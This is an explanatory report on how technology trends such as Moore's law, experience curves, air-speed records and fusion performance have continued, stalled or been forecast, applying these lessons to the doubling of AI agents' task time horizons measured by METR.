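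For passengers, each doubling in speed saves less time than the one before. A 6,000-kilometer flight takes six hours and 40 minutes at 900 kilometers per hour. Doubling the speed saves three hours and 20 minutes, and doubling it again saves half as much. Supersonic airliners also used a lot of fuel, and countries banned them from flying at full speed over land because of their sonic booms. Only Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 entered civilian service.

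Military buyers lost interest in faster planes because speed offered bombers less protection as anti-aircraft missiles improved, and because ballistic missiles could deliver nuclear weapons faster than any plane. Satellites also took over much of the work of spy planes. Lockheed built 32 SR-71 spy planes, and the US Air Force retired them for good in 1998.

### Rising costs without rising value

The three trends compare as follows:

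| Quantity | Steady period | Doubling time | Number of doublings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent beam energy of accelerators | 1930–1990 | About 2 years | 30–33 | Slowed to a doubling about every 5 years up to 2015 |
| Triple product of tokamaks | 1969–1995, but slowing throughout | 20 months on average | 15 | No record since 1995 |
| Air-speed record | 1906–1965, at an uneven pace | 9 years on average | 6 | Rose 6% by 1976, then stopped |

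In all three cases, the next step cost more while its value to the people paying stayed the same or fell. Larger budgets can keep such a trend going for a while. If the cost of a machine grows with the square root of its performance, as in part of Shiltsev's formula, ten times the money buys about 6.6 doublings of performance. The next 6.6 doublings require another tenfold increase in spending.

A trend can continue despite rising costs if sales rise too. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* notes that fusion's triple product once grew about as fast as the number of circuits on a chip, but the chip industry had a competitive product to sell at every stage. Chip factories also became more expensive, but sales helped pay for each new one. Fusion researchers had no electricity to sell, so they depended on governments and investors to keep funding work that might not become useful for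 decades.

### Telling an economic stop from a physical one

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have predicted the maximum speed of the last generation of engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. The economist's prediction was harder than it sounds. In the late 1960s, airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, and Boeing was designing a larger and faster supersonic airliner with US government money, so an economist who relied on the order books would have forecast a large market. But Congress stopped funding Boeing's project in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

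A better way to tell a physical limit from an economic one is to look at what was missing when a project stopped. In 2004, Intel had customers for the 4 GHz Pentium it had promised but couldn't deliver the chip, which points to a physical limit. In 1993, the Super Collider's builders had a design and several kilometers of tunnel, but Congress would not pay for the rest, which points to an economic limit. It also helps to check whether anyone has gone past the supposed limit when cost mattered less, as the X-15's engineers did.

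The distinction is not always this clear, because physics determines much of what the next step costs. A trend that stopped because of cost may also resume without bigger budgets if someone finds a cheaper method. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private US company, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC with magnets much stronger than ITER's. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, with four times ITER's density and about a fifth of its confinement time, which would give it a triple product almost as high as ITER's. If SPARC works as planned, that will suggest that the cost of large machines held tokamaks back more than a basic limit on confining plasma did. If it falls well short, the cause may be physical.

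## What keeps a quantity doubling for decades?

A technology can improve by the same percentage every year for decades only if something keeps offsetting the obstacles it meets. Engineers replace methods that have reached their limits, manufacturers learn as they produce more, companies spend more on research, and suppliers coordinate their plans. Most long trends have relied on several of these at once, so it is often hard to tell how much each contributed.

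### New methods in place of old ones

A single method rarely improves exponentially for long, but the best result available each year can still follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart if a new method takes over whenever the old one levels off. Suppose three methods each follow an S-curve and double their performance every year at first. Methods A, B and C have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and reach half their ceilings in years 0, 5 and 10, respectively.

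| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best available | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 33 | 15 | 33 | 32 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 67 | 59 | 67 | 79 |
| 8 | 10 | 89 | 200 | 200 | 199 |
| 10 | 10 | 97 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The straight line rises tenfold every five years, or doubles every 18 months. The best available method stays between 22% below the line and 6% above it, a difference that would be hard to see on a chart covering a hundredfold increase. The long-run doubling time depends on how often new methods arrive and how much higher each one's ceiling is than the last. If new methods came ten years apart instead of five, the doubling time would be three years, and the chart would look more like a staircase.

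A delay in the next method interrupts the trend. Suppose a fourth method has a ceiling of 10,000 and is due to reach 5,000 in year 15, but it arrives five years late. The best result in year 15 is then 970. Hard disks had a similar interruption while manufacturers waited for heat-assisted recording.

In computing, new technologies have repeatedly arrived in time to replace older ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil charted computing performance from 1900 to 2000 across five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Performance grew by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 47 doublings, one every 26 months. Moore's law applies only to the last of the five technologies, so it cannot explain the whole trend.

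A succession of technologies can produce growth that is faster than exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines series of world records, which follow the best technology of each period. Earlier researchers had treated six such trends as exponential, but a more detailed statistical analysis found that the doubling times were getting shorter in all six. Doubling times could shorten if new methods arrived more often or brought larger gains.

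Switching technologies can account for most of a long decline in cost, as it has in space launch. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, compiled data on more than 4,400 launches. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,900 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. That is 4.5 halvings, or one every 14 years on average, though the cost stopped falling between the end of the Apollo program and the early 1990s. Until 1995, the entire decline came from moving cargo to cheaper families of rockets, while costs within each family rose. Since then, costs within families have also fallen, but switching has still contributed more.

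New methods usually start out worse than the ones they will replace. In year 0 of the example, method B performs 60% as well as method A, so someone has to pay for its development before it is useful. Development can take decades. In 1986, researchers demonstrated the principle of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Chipmakers didn't use it in volume production until more than 30 years later. A forecaster can therefore look for possible successors in laboratories, but finding one doesn't show that it will be ready in time.

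### Learning from production

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, or the experience curve, generalizes this to other products:

cost = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−α)

Here Z is cumulative production (all the units made so far), c₀ and Z₀ are today's cost and cumulative production, and α measures how strongly cost falls as Z grows. Each doubling of Z cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of 0.32.

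Wright's law does not mention time, but Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 how it can produce a steady yearly decline. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Z = Z₀e^(rt), where r is its logarithmic growth rate. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = c₀ × (e^(rt))^(−α) = c₀ × e^(−αrt)

If production has grown exponentially for long enough, cumulative production grows at the same rate, and the cost falls exponentially at a logarithmic rate of α × r, where r is the logarithmic growth rate of production. With a 20% cost cut per doubling and production growing 30% a year, r is ln 1.3, or 0.262, and α × r is 0.084. The cost then falls by about 8% a year and halves every eight years. If r drops by half, production grows 14% a year, and the cost falls by about 4% a year and halves every 16 years.

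The fall in cost can therefore slow even if Wright's law still holds. At 30% growth, cumulative production doubles every 2.6 years. If annual production then stops growing, the next three doublings take 4.3, 8.7 and 17 years. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%, but the cuts come further and further apart.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked Sahal's result on 62 technologies with ten to 39 years of data each. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the value of α they measured was close to the one Sahal's formula gave. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check on 51 products with a different statistical model. The percentages below follow from their estimates:

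| Product | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Cost cut per doubling | Yearly cost decline from Sahal's formula | Measured yearly cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM memory | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

On a logarithmic scale, the cost of transistors fell about four times as fast as that of solar modules. Transistor production grew 1.8 times as fast, and transistor cost responded 2.2 times as strongly to each doubling of production. Wind turbine production also grew fast, but turbine cost fell slowly, so fast growth in production was not enough on its own.

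### Does production cause the savings?

A close fit between production and cost doesn't show that producing more makes a product cheaper. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can also cause production to grow. Improvements from other industries may reduce costs too, regardless of how much of the product has been made.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War to separate these effects. Demand for weapons depended mainly on battlefield needs rather than price. Production rose rapidly, leveled off and then fell, rather than following the smooth exponential growth that normally makes experience and time hard to tell apart. For one armored car built by Ford, output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car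 kept decreasing as the total number built grew.

The researchers combined 152 monthly series on labor productivity with cost data for more than 500 products and indices of contract prices. They attributed roughly half the cost decline to production experience and half to a time trend independent of it. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. If this split applied to the earlier example, halving the logarithmic growth rate of production would slow the cost decline from 8% a year to about 6%, rather than 4%.

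The wartime data are the best evidence here that production itself lowers costs, but the effect varied widely between products, and the study could not separate the effect of workers learning by doing from that of research and other improvements that may have grown along with production. Experience may also matter less than it seems when factories acquire better equipment as they expand. An earlier study of wartime Liberty ships, which Lafond and his co-authors discuss, attributed most of the improvement in labor productivity to equipment and other capital.

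An industry's experience curve can also include changes of technology. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that each doubling of the total payload sent to orbit cut the average launch cost by 21%. Within a single family of rockets, each doubling of that family's total payload cut the cost by only about 6%. Most of the industry's apparent learning therefore came from switching to new families of rockets, and launching more of the same rockets may not lead to further switches.

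### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. To test this for Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of male college graduates. This gave an "effective" number of researchers, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years, so research productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year.

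The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts as work on Moore's law, because chip companies also developed products that had little to do with making transistors smaller. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses patents to estimate each company's relevant share, and the increase ranges from eightfold to 26-fold depending on the method. Even at the lowest estimate, effort doubled three times. The paper also assumes that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so if progress had already slowed by 2014, research productivity fell further than estimated.

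Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is a strange baseline. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the chip density of the early 1970s is a much bigger step than the first doubling, so it is not surprising that it takes more researchers. By this reasoning, productivity has soared, because each researcher now adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are "harder to find", but the percentage gain per researcher is what matters for keeping a quantity doubling at the same pace, and that has fallen.

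Factories have become more expensive as well. According to a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, or a thousandfold in 40 years. For factories to take up a constant share of revenue, sales per factory also have to double every four years, or grow 19% a year. Chipmakers achieved this partly by selling more chips and partly by concentrating production in fewer companies. TSMC, for example, spreads the cost of a factory over many customers who would once have needed their own. This concentration can only continue until a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

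### Eroom's law in drug development

Drug development seems to be the opposite of Moore's law. In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues pointed out that spending on research and development per new drug, adjusted for inflation, had doubled about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's name spelled backward. Companies spent far more on research in 2010 than in 1950, but the number of new drugs approved each year stayed roughly level.

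The rate at which research became less productive was similar in both industries. Doubling the cost of a new drug every nine years means that each dollar bought about 7% fewer drugs every year, close to the decline Bloom and colleagues found for chips. Their figures for corn are similar too:

| Field | Measure of effort | Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Effective number of researchers | 1971–2014 | 10 years | 4.2 | Transistor counts doubled every two years |
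| Corn seeds | Effective number of researchers | 1969–2009 | 9 years | 4.5 | Yields of corn and three other crops grew about 1.5% a year |
| New drugs | Spending per drug | 1950–2010 | 9 years | 6–7 | A roughly level number of new drugs each year |

These results are not directly comparable, because they measure progress as percentage growth for chips and crops but as the number of new products for drugs. A steady flow of new drugs still adds to the medicines available, though by a shrinking percentage. Even so, the results show that fields with falling research productivity can progress at very different rates. Extra researchers kept chips improving exponentially, while similar growth in spending on drug research produced only a steady flow of new drugs.

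Chips have probably kept improving for decades partly because better chips create demand for more computing, and engineers use computers built with them to design the next generation. A new drug, by contrast, has to improve on older ones that remain available, often as cheap generics, so drug companies tend to find less room for improvement in diseases that already have good treatments.

Eroom's law seems to have stopped holding around 2010. Over the next decade, regulators approved more new drugs a year than before, and spending per drug stopped rising at its old pace. A shift toward cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often accept smaller trials, probably helped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from companies developing different kinds of drugs rather than from cheaper research on the same diseases.

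### Did Moore's law fulfill itself?

To introduce a new manufacturing generation, a chipmaker needs lithography machines, chemicals, masks and design software from other companies, and a delay in one can hold up the rest. A supplier that finishes early gains little, because its customers can't use the product yet. Each company therefore benefits from knowing when the others expect to be ready.

The US semiconductor industry began publishing shared roadmaps in the early 1990s, and these became international by the end of the decade. They listed what each part of a chip would have to achieve by a given year and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in production. Moore's law thus became a schedule, and Bloom and colleagues note that research programs often treat doubling the number of transistors as a target. Companies also had a competitive reason to keep up, since each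 expected its rivals to meet the schedule.

This is why many people call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The best evidence for it is that new manufacturing generations came at shorter intervals from the mid-1990s, which Flamm links to this coordination. The roadmaps therefore probably sped up progress for about two decades.

But a shared target cannot explain the whole trend. Components per chip had already been doubling every year since 1959 when Moore published his forecast. Despite its roadmaps, the chip industry couldn't keep the doubling time at two years after 2014 or move to the larger wafers it had planned. Hard-disk makers also had roadmaps and repeatedly fell short of them. Beer and many of the other products that Nagy and colleagues studied improved exponentially without any famous law to serve as a target.

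A target works only if engineers have a way to reach it. If carmakers had agreed to double fuel economy every two years, a car that went 25 miles on a gallon would have had to go 1,600 miles after 12 years. Coordination could not have achieved that for an ordinary car. Chips, however, consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that engineers could keep shrinking, so the roadmap helped companies take each step at the same time. It also helped justify the rising research budgets, but chip sales had to pay for them.

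### Calendar time or cumulative investment?

Plotting progress against the date usually gives about as good a fit as plotting it against cumulative production or investment, even if progress depends on production and research rather than on time itself. When cumulative production grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line with time, so a trend that is straight on one chart is also straight on the other.

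Years of unusually fast or slow production growth give only limited help in separating the effects of time and experience. Cumulative production is a sum over many years, so booms and slumps are smoothed out. If annual production grows about 30% a year, a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only a little over a third as much as the growth of annual production. Nagy and colleagues found that a model including both time and experience fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign that it could not reliably separate the two.

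In space launch, cumulative experience explains costs slightly better than the passage of time does. Terzi and Nicoli find that the total payload launched explains 79% of the variation in the logarithm of launch costs since 1960, while the date explains 74%. Neither accounts for the stall after Apollo, when total payload kept growing but costs did not fall. The learning rate, which is the percentage drop in cost with each doubling of total payload, also rose from 17% during the Cold War to 44% afterward. They suggest that governments competing for prestige cared less about cost than the private companies that came later.

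Other evidence favors time. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compared time with measures of effort as explanations for progress. According to a summary by Lafond and colleagues, costs fell exponentially even in fields where patents per year, used as a measure of effort, did not grow exponentially. Time may predict progress well because it stands in for advances elsewhere, such as better materials, computers and scientific knowledge, which reach an industry regardless of how much it produces.

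The choice matters most when growth in production or investment changes. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, examined the lifespans of satellites, using the year each one ended its service. The yearly number had risen quickly and then leveled off, so the cumulative total was no longer growing exponentially. An exponential curve based on time and a Wright curve based on the number of satellites both fit the past reasonably well, but they predicted different future lifespans. The data left out the 43% of satellites still in orbit, including some that no longer work, so they cannot show which curve is better.

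If investment keeps growing as before, the date is therefore usually good enough for forecasting progress, and nobody has to forecast investment separately. The date is a poor guide if investment speeds up or slows down. The wartime study suggests that progress would then change by less than Wright's law alone implies, because part of that progress does not depend on an industry's own production. The same difficulty applies to AI agents, because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for training during the years in which METR measured its seven-month doubling time.

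## How well have steady trends predicted later progress?

Forecasts that extend a technology's past rate of improvement have worked fairly well on average. Researchers have tested thousands of them and found that the errors grow predictably with time, so a forecaster can estimate how far off a prediction is likely to be. But most of the tests cover technologies that improve slowly, such as plastics and metals. For a trend as fast as that of AI agents, a forecast range based on past errors becomes very wide within a few years.

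### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of forecasting rules. They included a technology only if its records covered at least ten years without a gap and used the same unit throughout, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. They then tested the rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and using it to predict a later cost that is already on record.

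Two of the six rules were Wright's law and a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. A third, proposed by Goddard, predicts cost from annual production alone, on the theory that large factories are cheaper to run per unit. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright and Moore, and a combination of Wright and Goddard.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, while Moore's law and the Wright–Goddard combination did somewhat worse over long ones. These differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, with beer easy to forecast and more erratic technologies harder.

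The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where predicting twice the true cost is as bad as predicting half of it. The square root of the error was substantial at the start and rose steadily by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error they expected was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21. Because the ranges show the expected error, an outcome outside them would not be unusual.

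### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues forecast from a trend line through all the past data. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, which starts from the latest cost. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the underlying trend, which is negative when costs fall. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility.

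To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest log cost. The estimate is the total change over the past m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values. The expected squared error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. A new shock occurs each year, and because the shocks are independent, some cancel out. Their variances add up to τ × K², so the typical error they cause grows only with the square root of time.

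The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend. Past shocks distort the estimated drift by a typical amount of K/√m. The forecast repeats this error in the same direction every year, so after τ years the error has grown to τ × K/√m. Squaring this gives τ² × K²/m.

When a forecast is based on five years of past changes, future shocks contribute five times as much as trend uncertainty to the squared error one year ahead. The two contribute equally five years ahead, and trend uncertainty contributes four times as much as future shocks 20 years ahead. In general, trend uncertainty contributes more once the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

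### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They deliberately used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility so that they could pool results from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, meaning that an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. They added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore also make up for something else the model leaves out,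 such as lasting changes in the drift.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. In longer forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. Forecasts improved when they used more past data, up to 16 years, the most the researchers could test properly. If improvement rates often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

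### Solar modules and hard disks

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of solar module prices, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year and gave it a 5% chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013. For 2025, their formula gives a central estimate of $0.25 per watt and a 95% range from $0.05 to $1.23, in 2013 dollars.

The actual price in 2025 was about 10 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars, which is inside the range but near the bottom. Manufacturers were selling at a loss, so a sustainable price would have been closer to the forecast. The result still only weakly supports the model, because the top of the range is about 25 times the bottom and few plausible prices would have fallen outside it.

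The estimated trend for solar also depends on the length of the data series. Lafond and colleagues estimated a drift of −0.10 from 34 years of data and −0.121 from 41 years. Starting from the 2013 price, the steeper drift lowers the central estimate for 2025 from 25 cents to 19.

Hard disk prices fell far more slowly after 2009 than their earlier trend implied. In Farmer and Lafond's data, disk costs had a drift of −0.58, which halves the cost every 14 months, and a volatility of 0.32. Extending that trend from about $200 per terabyte in 2009 gives 34 cents per terabyte in 2020, with a 95% range of 1 cent to $11 even after allowing for correlated shocks. The average price in 2020 was around $30 per terabyte. The model assumes a constant drift, but disk makers had run into a physical limit that slowed the decline.

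Other tests have had mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test that used transistor counts up to 2014 to forecast the next four years. All the later chips fell within the predicted range. In a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies, however, forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws were too pessimistic, as were experts' forecasts. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

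### Does knowing future production help?

In hindcasts across 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law, which uses information about production, predicted only slightly better than Moore's law. They had even supplied Wright's law with the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The two rules' errors were usually in the same direction and similar in size.

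Their error formula for Wright's law explains why:

σ² × (τ + τ²/m × f²/(p² + s²))

Here σ is the volatility that remains after accounting for production, p and f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and future, and s measures how much past growth fluctuated. If production grows at the same steady rate throughout, the last fraction equals one and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Fluctuations in past growth make the fraction smaller, because a forecaster learns more about the effect of production when production varies.

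For solar modules, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, with fluctuations of 0.133. This makes the fraction 0.85, so trend uncertainty contributes only 15% less to the squared error. The remaining volatility is 0.145, compared with 0.153 for Moore's law, and the central forecasts are nearly the same.

But Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier test, by Alberth in 2008, in which experience curves did much better than time trends.

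### How rare is a doubling within a year?

Good records of performance exist for only a few dozen technologies. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to estimate improvement rates for nearly all the others. They sorted US patents into 1,757 fields, each with a common function and scientific basis, and calculated how central each field's patents were in the patent citation network. Earlier work had linked this centrality to faster improvement in technologies with measured rates.

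Most fields improve slowly. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that more than 80% improve by less than 25% a year. At 25%, performance takes just over three years to double. The estimates range from 2% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216% for a group of information-exchange systems.

By the study's estimate, integrated circuits improve by 36.5% a year. Only 201 fields improve faster, and the twentieth-fastest improves by 142%, so between 20 and 201 fields, or 1% to 11% of the total, double within a year. METR's original seven-month doubling time means growth of 228% a year, slightly more than the fastest field. If the study's percentages are logarithmic rates, like the drift in Farmer and Lafond's model, the agent trend's rate is 119%, just outside the top 20.

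The highest estimated rates of improvement are the hardest to check. Magee told MIT News that the fields improving faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms, and Singh said that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software. The earlier study of measured rates covered 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. A seven-month doubling time looks rare in the patent data, but the data don't show how long such a rate usually lasts.

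### Forecasting a series that doubles every seven months

Suppose a quantity has doubled every seven months for six years. Its natural logarithm has risen by 1.19 a year (ln 2 × 12/7), and m, the number of yearly changes, is 6. We still need to assume a volatility.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are also more volatile. They fitted two curves to this relationship:

- K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement
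- K = 0.51 × (yearly improvement)^0.72

For an improvement rate of 1.19, these give volatilities of 0.92 and 0.57. A typical shock multiplies or divides the year's result by about 2.5 at a volatility of 0.92, and by about 1.8 at 0.57. Both volatilities are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, had an improvement rate of 0.84. Its volatility was 0.83.

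The formula gives these 80% ranges for growth from the latest value:

| Assumption | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues exactly | 11 times | 116 times |
| Volatility 0.57 | 3.3 to 36 times | 18 to 760 times |
| Volatility 0.57, correlated shocks | 2.6 to 44 times | 11 to 1,300 times |
| Volatility 0.92 | 1.6 to 74 times | 5.5 to 2,400 times |

The four-year range in the second row corresponds to average doubling times of 5 to 11.5 months, and the one in the last row corresponds to about 4 to 20 months. Even doubling every 20 months would be faster than Moore's law.

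These ranges look less extreme when measured in time. At a volatility of 0.57, the four-year forecast could be too high or too low by a factor of 6.6, which is 2.7 doublings, or 19 months of progress. The range is therefore just over three years wide, compared with about two years for Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when the time horizon will reach one month.

A smoother series would justify a narrower range. But six yearly changes are too few to measure volatility well, and estimating it from those changes alone would require a range about 15% wider on a logarithmic scale. Another limitation is that the formula has been tested on the costs of established products, while the time horizon measures what the best new model can do.

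### Which technologies get into the data

People seldom name a trend until it has run fast for years, and they keep citing the ones that lasted. Moore's law is famous partly because it continued. Datasets covering many technologies should reduce this selection bias, but they can only include what someone thought worth recording. Nagy and colleagues chose technologies for which data were available. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" in their data, which come from experience curves that others had published.

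Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies adds to the problem. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, gas-fired power plants and Brazilian ethanol. Some of the 13, such as crude oil and corn, are commodities that few people would have expected to improve like chips. But they decided what to drop by looking at each complete series, which a forecaster partway through could not have done. A technology that improved for a while and then lost its gains could therefore drop out of the test, along with the failed forecasts of its progress.

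Farmer and Lafond checked their results by repeatedly removing half of the technologies at random, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. This rules out a few unusual series as the cause of the result. It doesn't address selection bias, because every half comes from the same favorable collection.

Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and many of those series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. They end before the oil crises of the 1970s, which raised the price of the raw materials for plastics. Only the costs of transistors, DRAM memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by 30% or more a year, and no other cost fell by more than about 11%. The thousands of forecasts therefore provide very little evidence about fast trends. The cost declines for at least two of the five fast technologies, hard disks and DNA sequencing, later slowed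 sharply.

### Sudden jumps

A random walk with modest shocks assumes that progress is fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for exceptions and measured each jump by how many years early it came, compared with the previous trend. If a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, it would take 100 years to reach 800. Reaching 800 in five years would therefore be a jump of 95 years.

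*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them (32%) had at least one clear jump to more than a century ahead of the trend. It attributes these jumps to ten events. For example, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed.

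The selection here has the opposite bias, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent count posted on the forum LessWrong, found 12 big jumps in 50 technologies. If a stricter check confirmed a third of them, as the post supposes, the share of technologies with big jumps would be 8%. Even in AI Impacts' trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

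Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data, but the two results are compatible. A record changes as soon as one machine beats it, however expensive that machine is. The average cost of an established product changes more gradually, because a new method must first become affordable and spread through the industry. The best AI agent's time horizon is more like a record, so the cost data may make its future progress look smoother than it will be.

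Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them harder to find in fast trends. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so a century of progress was 41 degrees, and a single new material exceeded that in 1987. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, even a ten-year jump would be a sudden increase of about 145,000 times. AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in particle accelerators, long-distance telecommunications or the ratings of chess programs, but a sudden gain of two or three doublings in a fast trend would not have counted.

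Progress can also move far ahead of an earlier trend without any one large jump. After 2007, DNA sequencing costs fell almost as much in about four years as they would have in 16 on the earlier trend.

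## Can the data show in advance that a trend is about to bend?

Past data rarely give much warning of a bend. An early S-curve is so close to an exponential that forecasters can fit curves with very different ceilings to the same points. By the time the difference is obvious, growth has already slowed. A bend in AI time horizons is especially hard to detect early because each measurement is so uncertain. Knowing what drives a trend has sometimes given better warning than the trend line, though it has also misled forecasters.

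### How far an S-curve falls behind

Suppose an exponential would have reached x by now, and an S-curve with the same early growth has a ceiling of K. The S-curve then stands at

x × 1/(1 + x/K)

Its current growth rate is lower by the same factor, so its doubling time is 1 + x/K times as long as it was at the start. For a quantity that at first doubles every seven months, this gives:

| Time | x/K | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time |
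|---|---|---|---|
| 23 months before the inflection point | 0.1 | 9% | 7.7 months |
| 14 months before | 0.25 | 20% | 8.8 months |
| 7 months before | 0.5 | 33% | 10.5 months |
| Inflection point | 1 | 50% | 14 months |
| 7 months after | 2 | 67% | 21 months |

Almost two years before the inflection point, the doubling time has lengthened by only three weeks.

A forecaster has to work out the ceiling from this small shortfall. The ceiling is 19 times x if the shortfall is 5%, nine times x if it is 10%, and four times x if it is 20%. With no shortfall, there is no ceiling. An error of a few percentage points can therefore change the estimated ceiling severalfold. The forecaster doesn't know x either, because the exponential is estimated from the same data, and assuming a slightly longer doubling time would remove much of the shortfall.

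METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when only the left side of the curve is available. Its other reason is that the trend has shown no slowdown so far. That reason is weaker, because an S-curve with a distant enough ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does.

### The error bars on time horizons

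In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The lower ends are 45% and 47% below the estimates, so a 9% shortfall would be undetectable in any single model, and even the 50% shortfall at the inflection point is barely larger than the margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an even wider 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

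These intervals overstate the problem in one respect. They show how much the estimates might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR tests most models on largely the same tasks, and an error shared by all the models doesn't change the doubling time.

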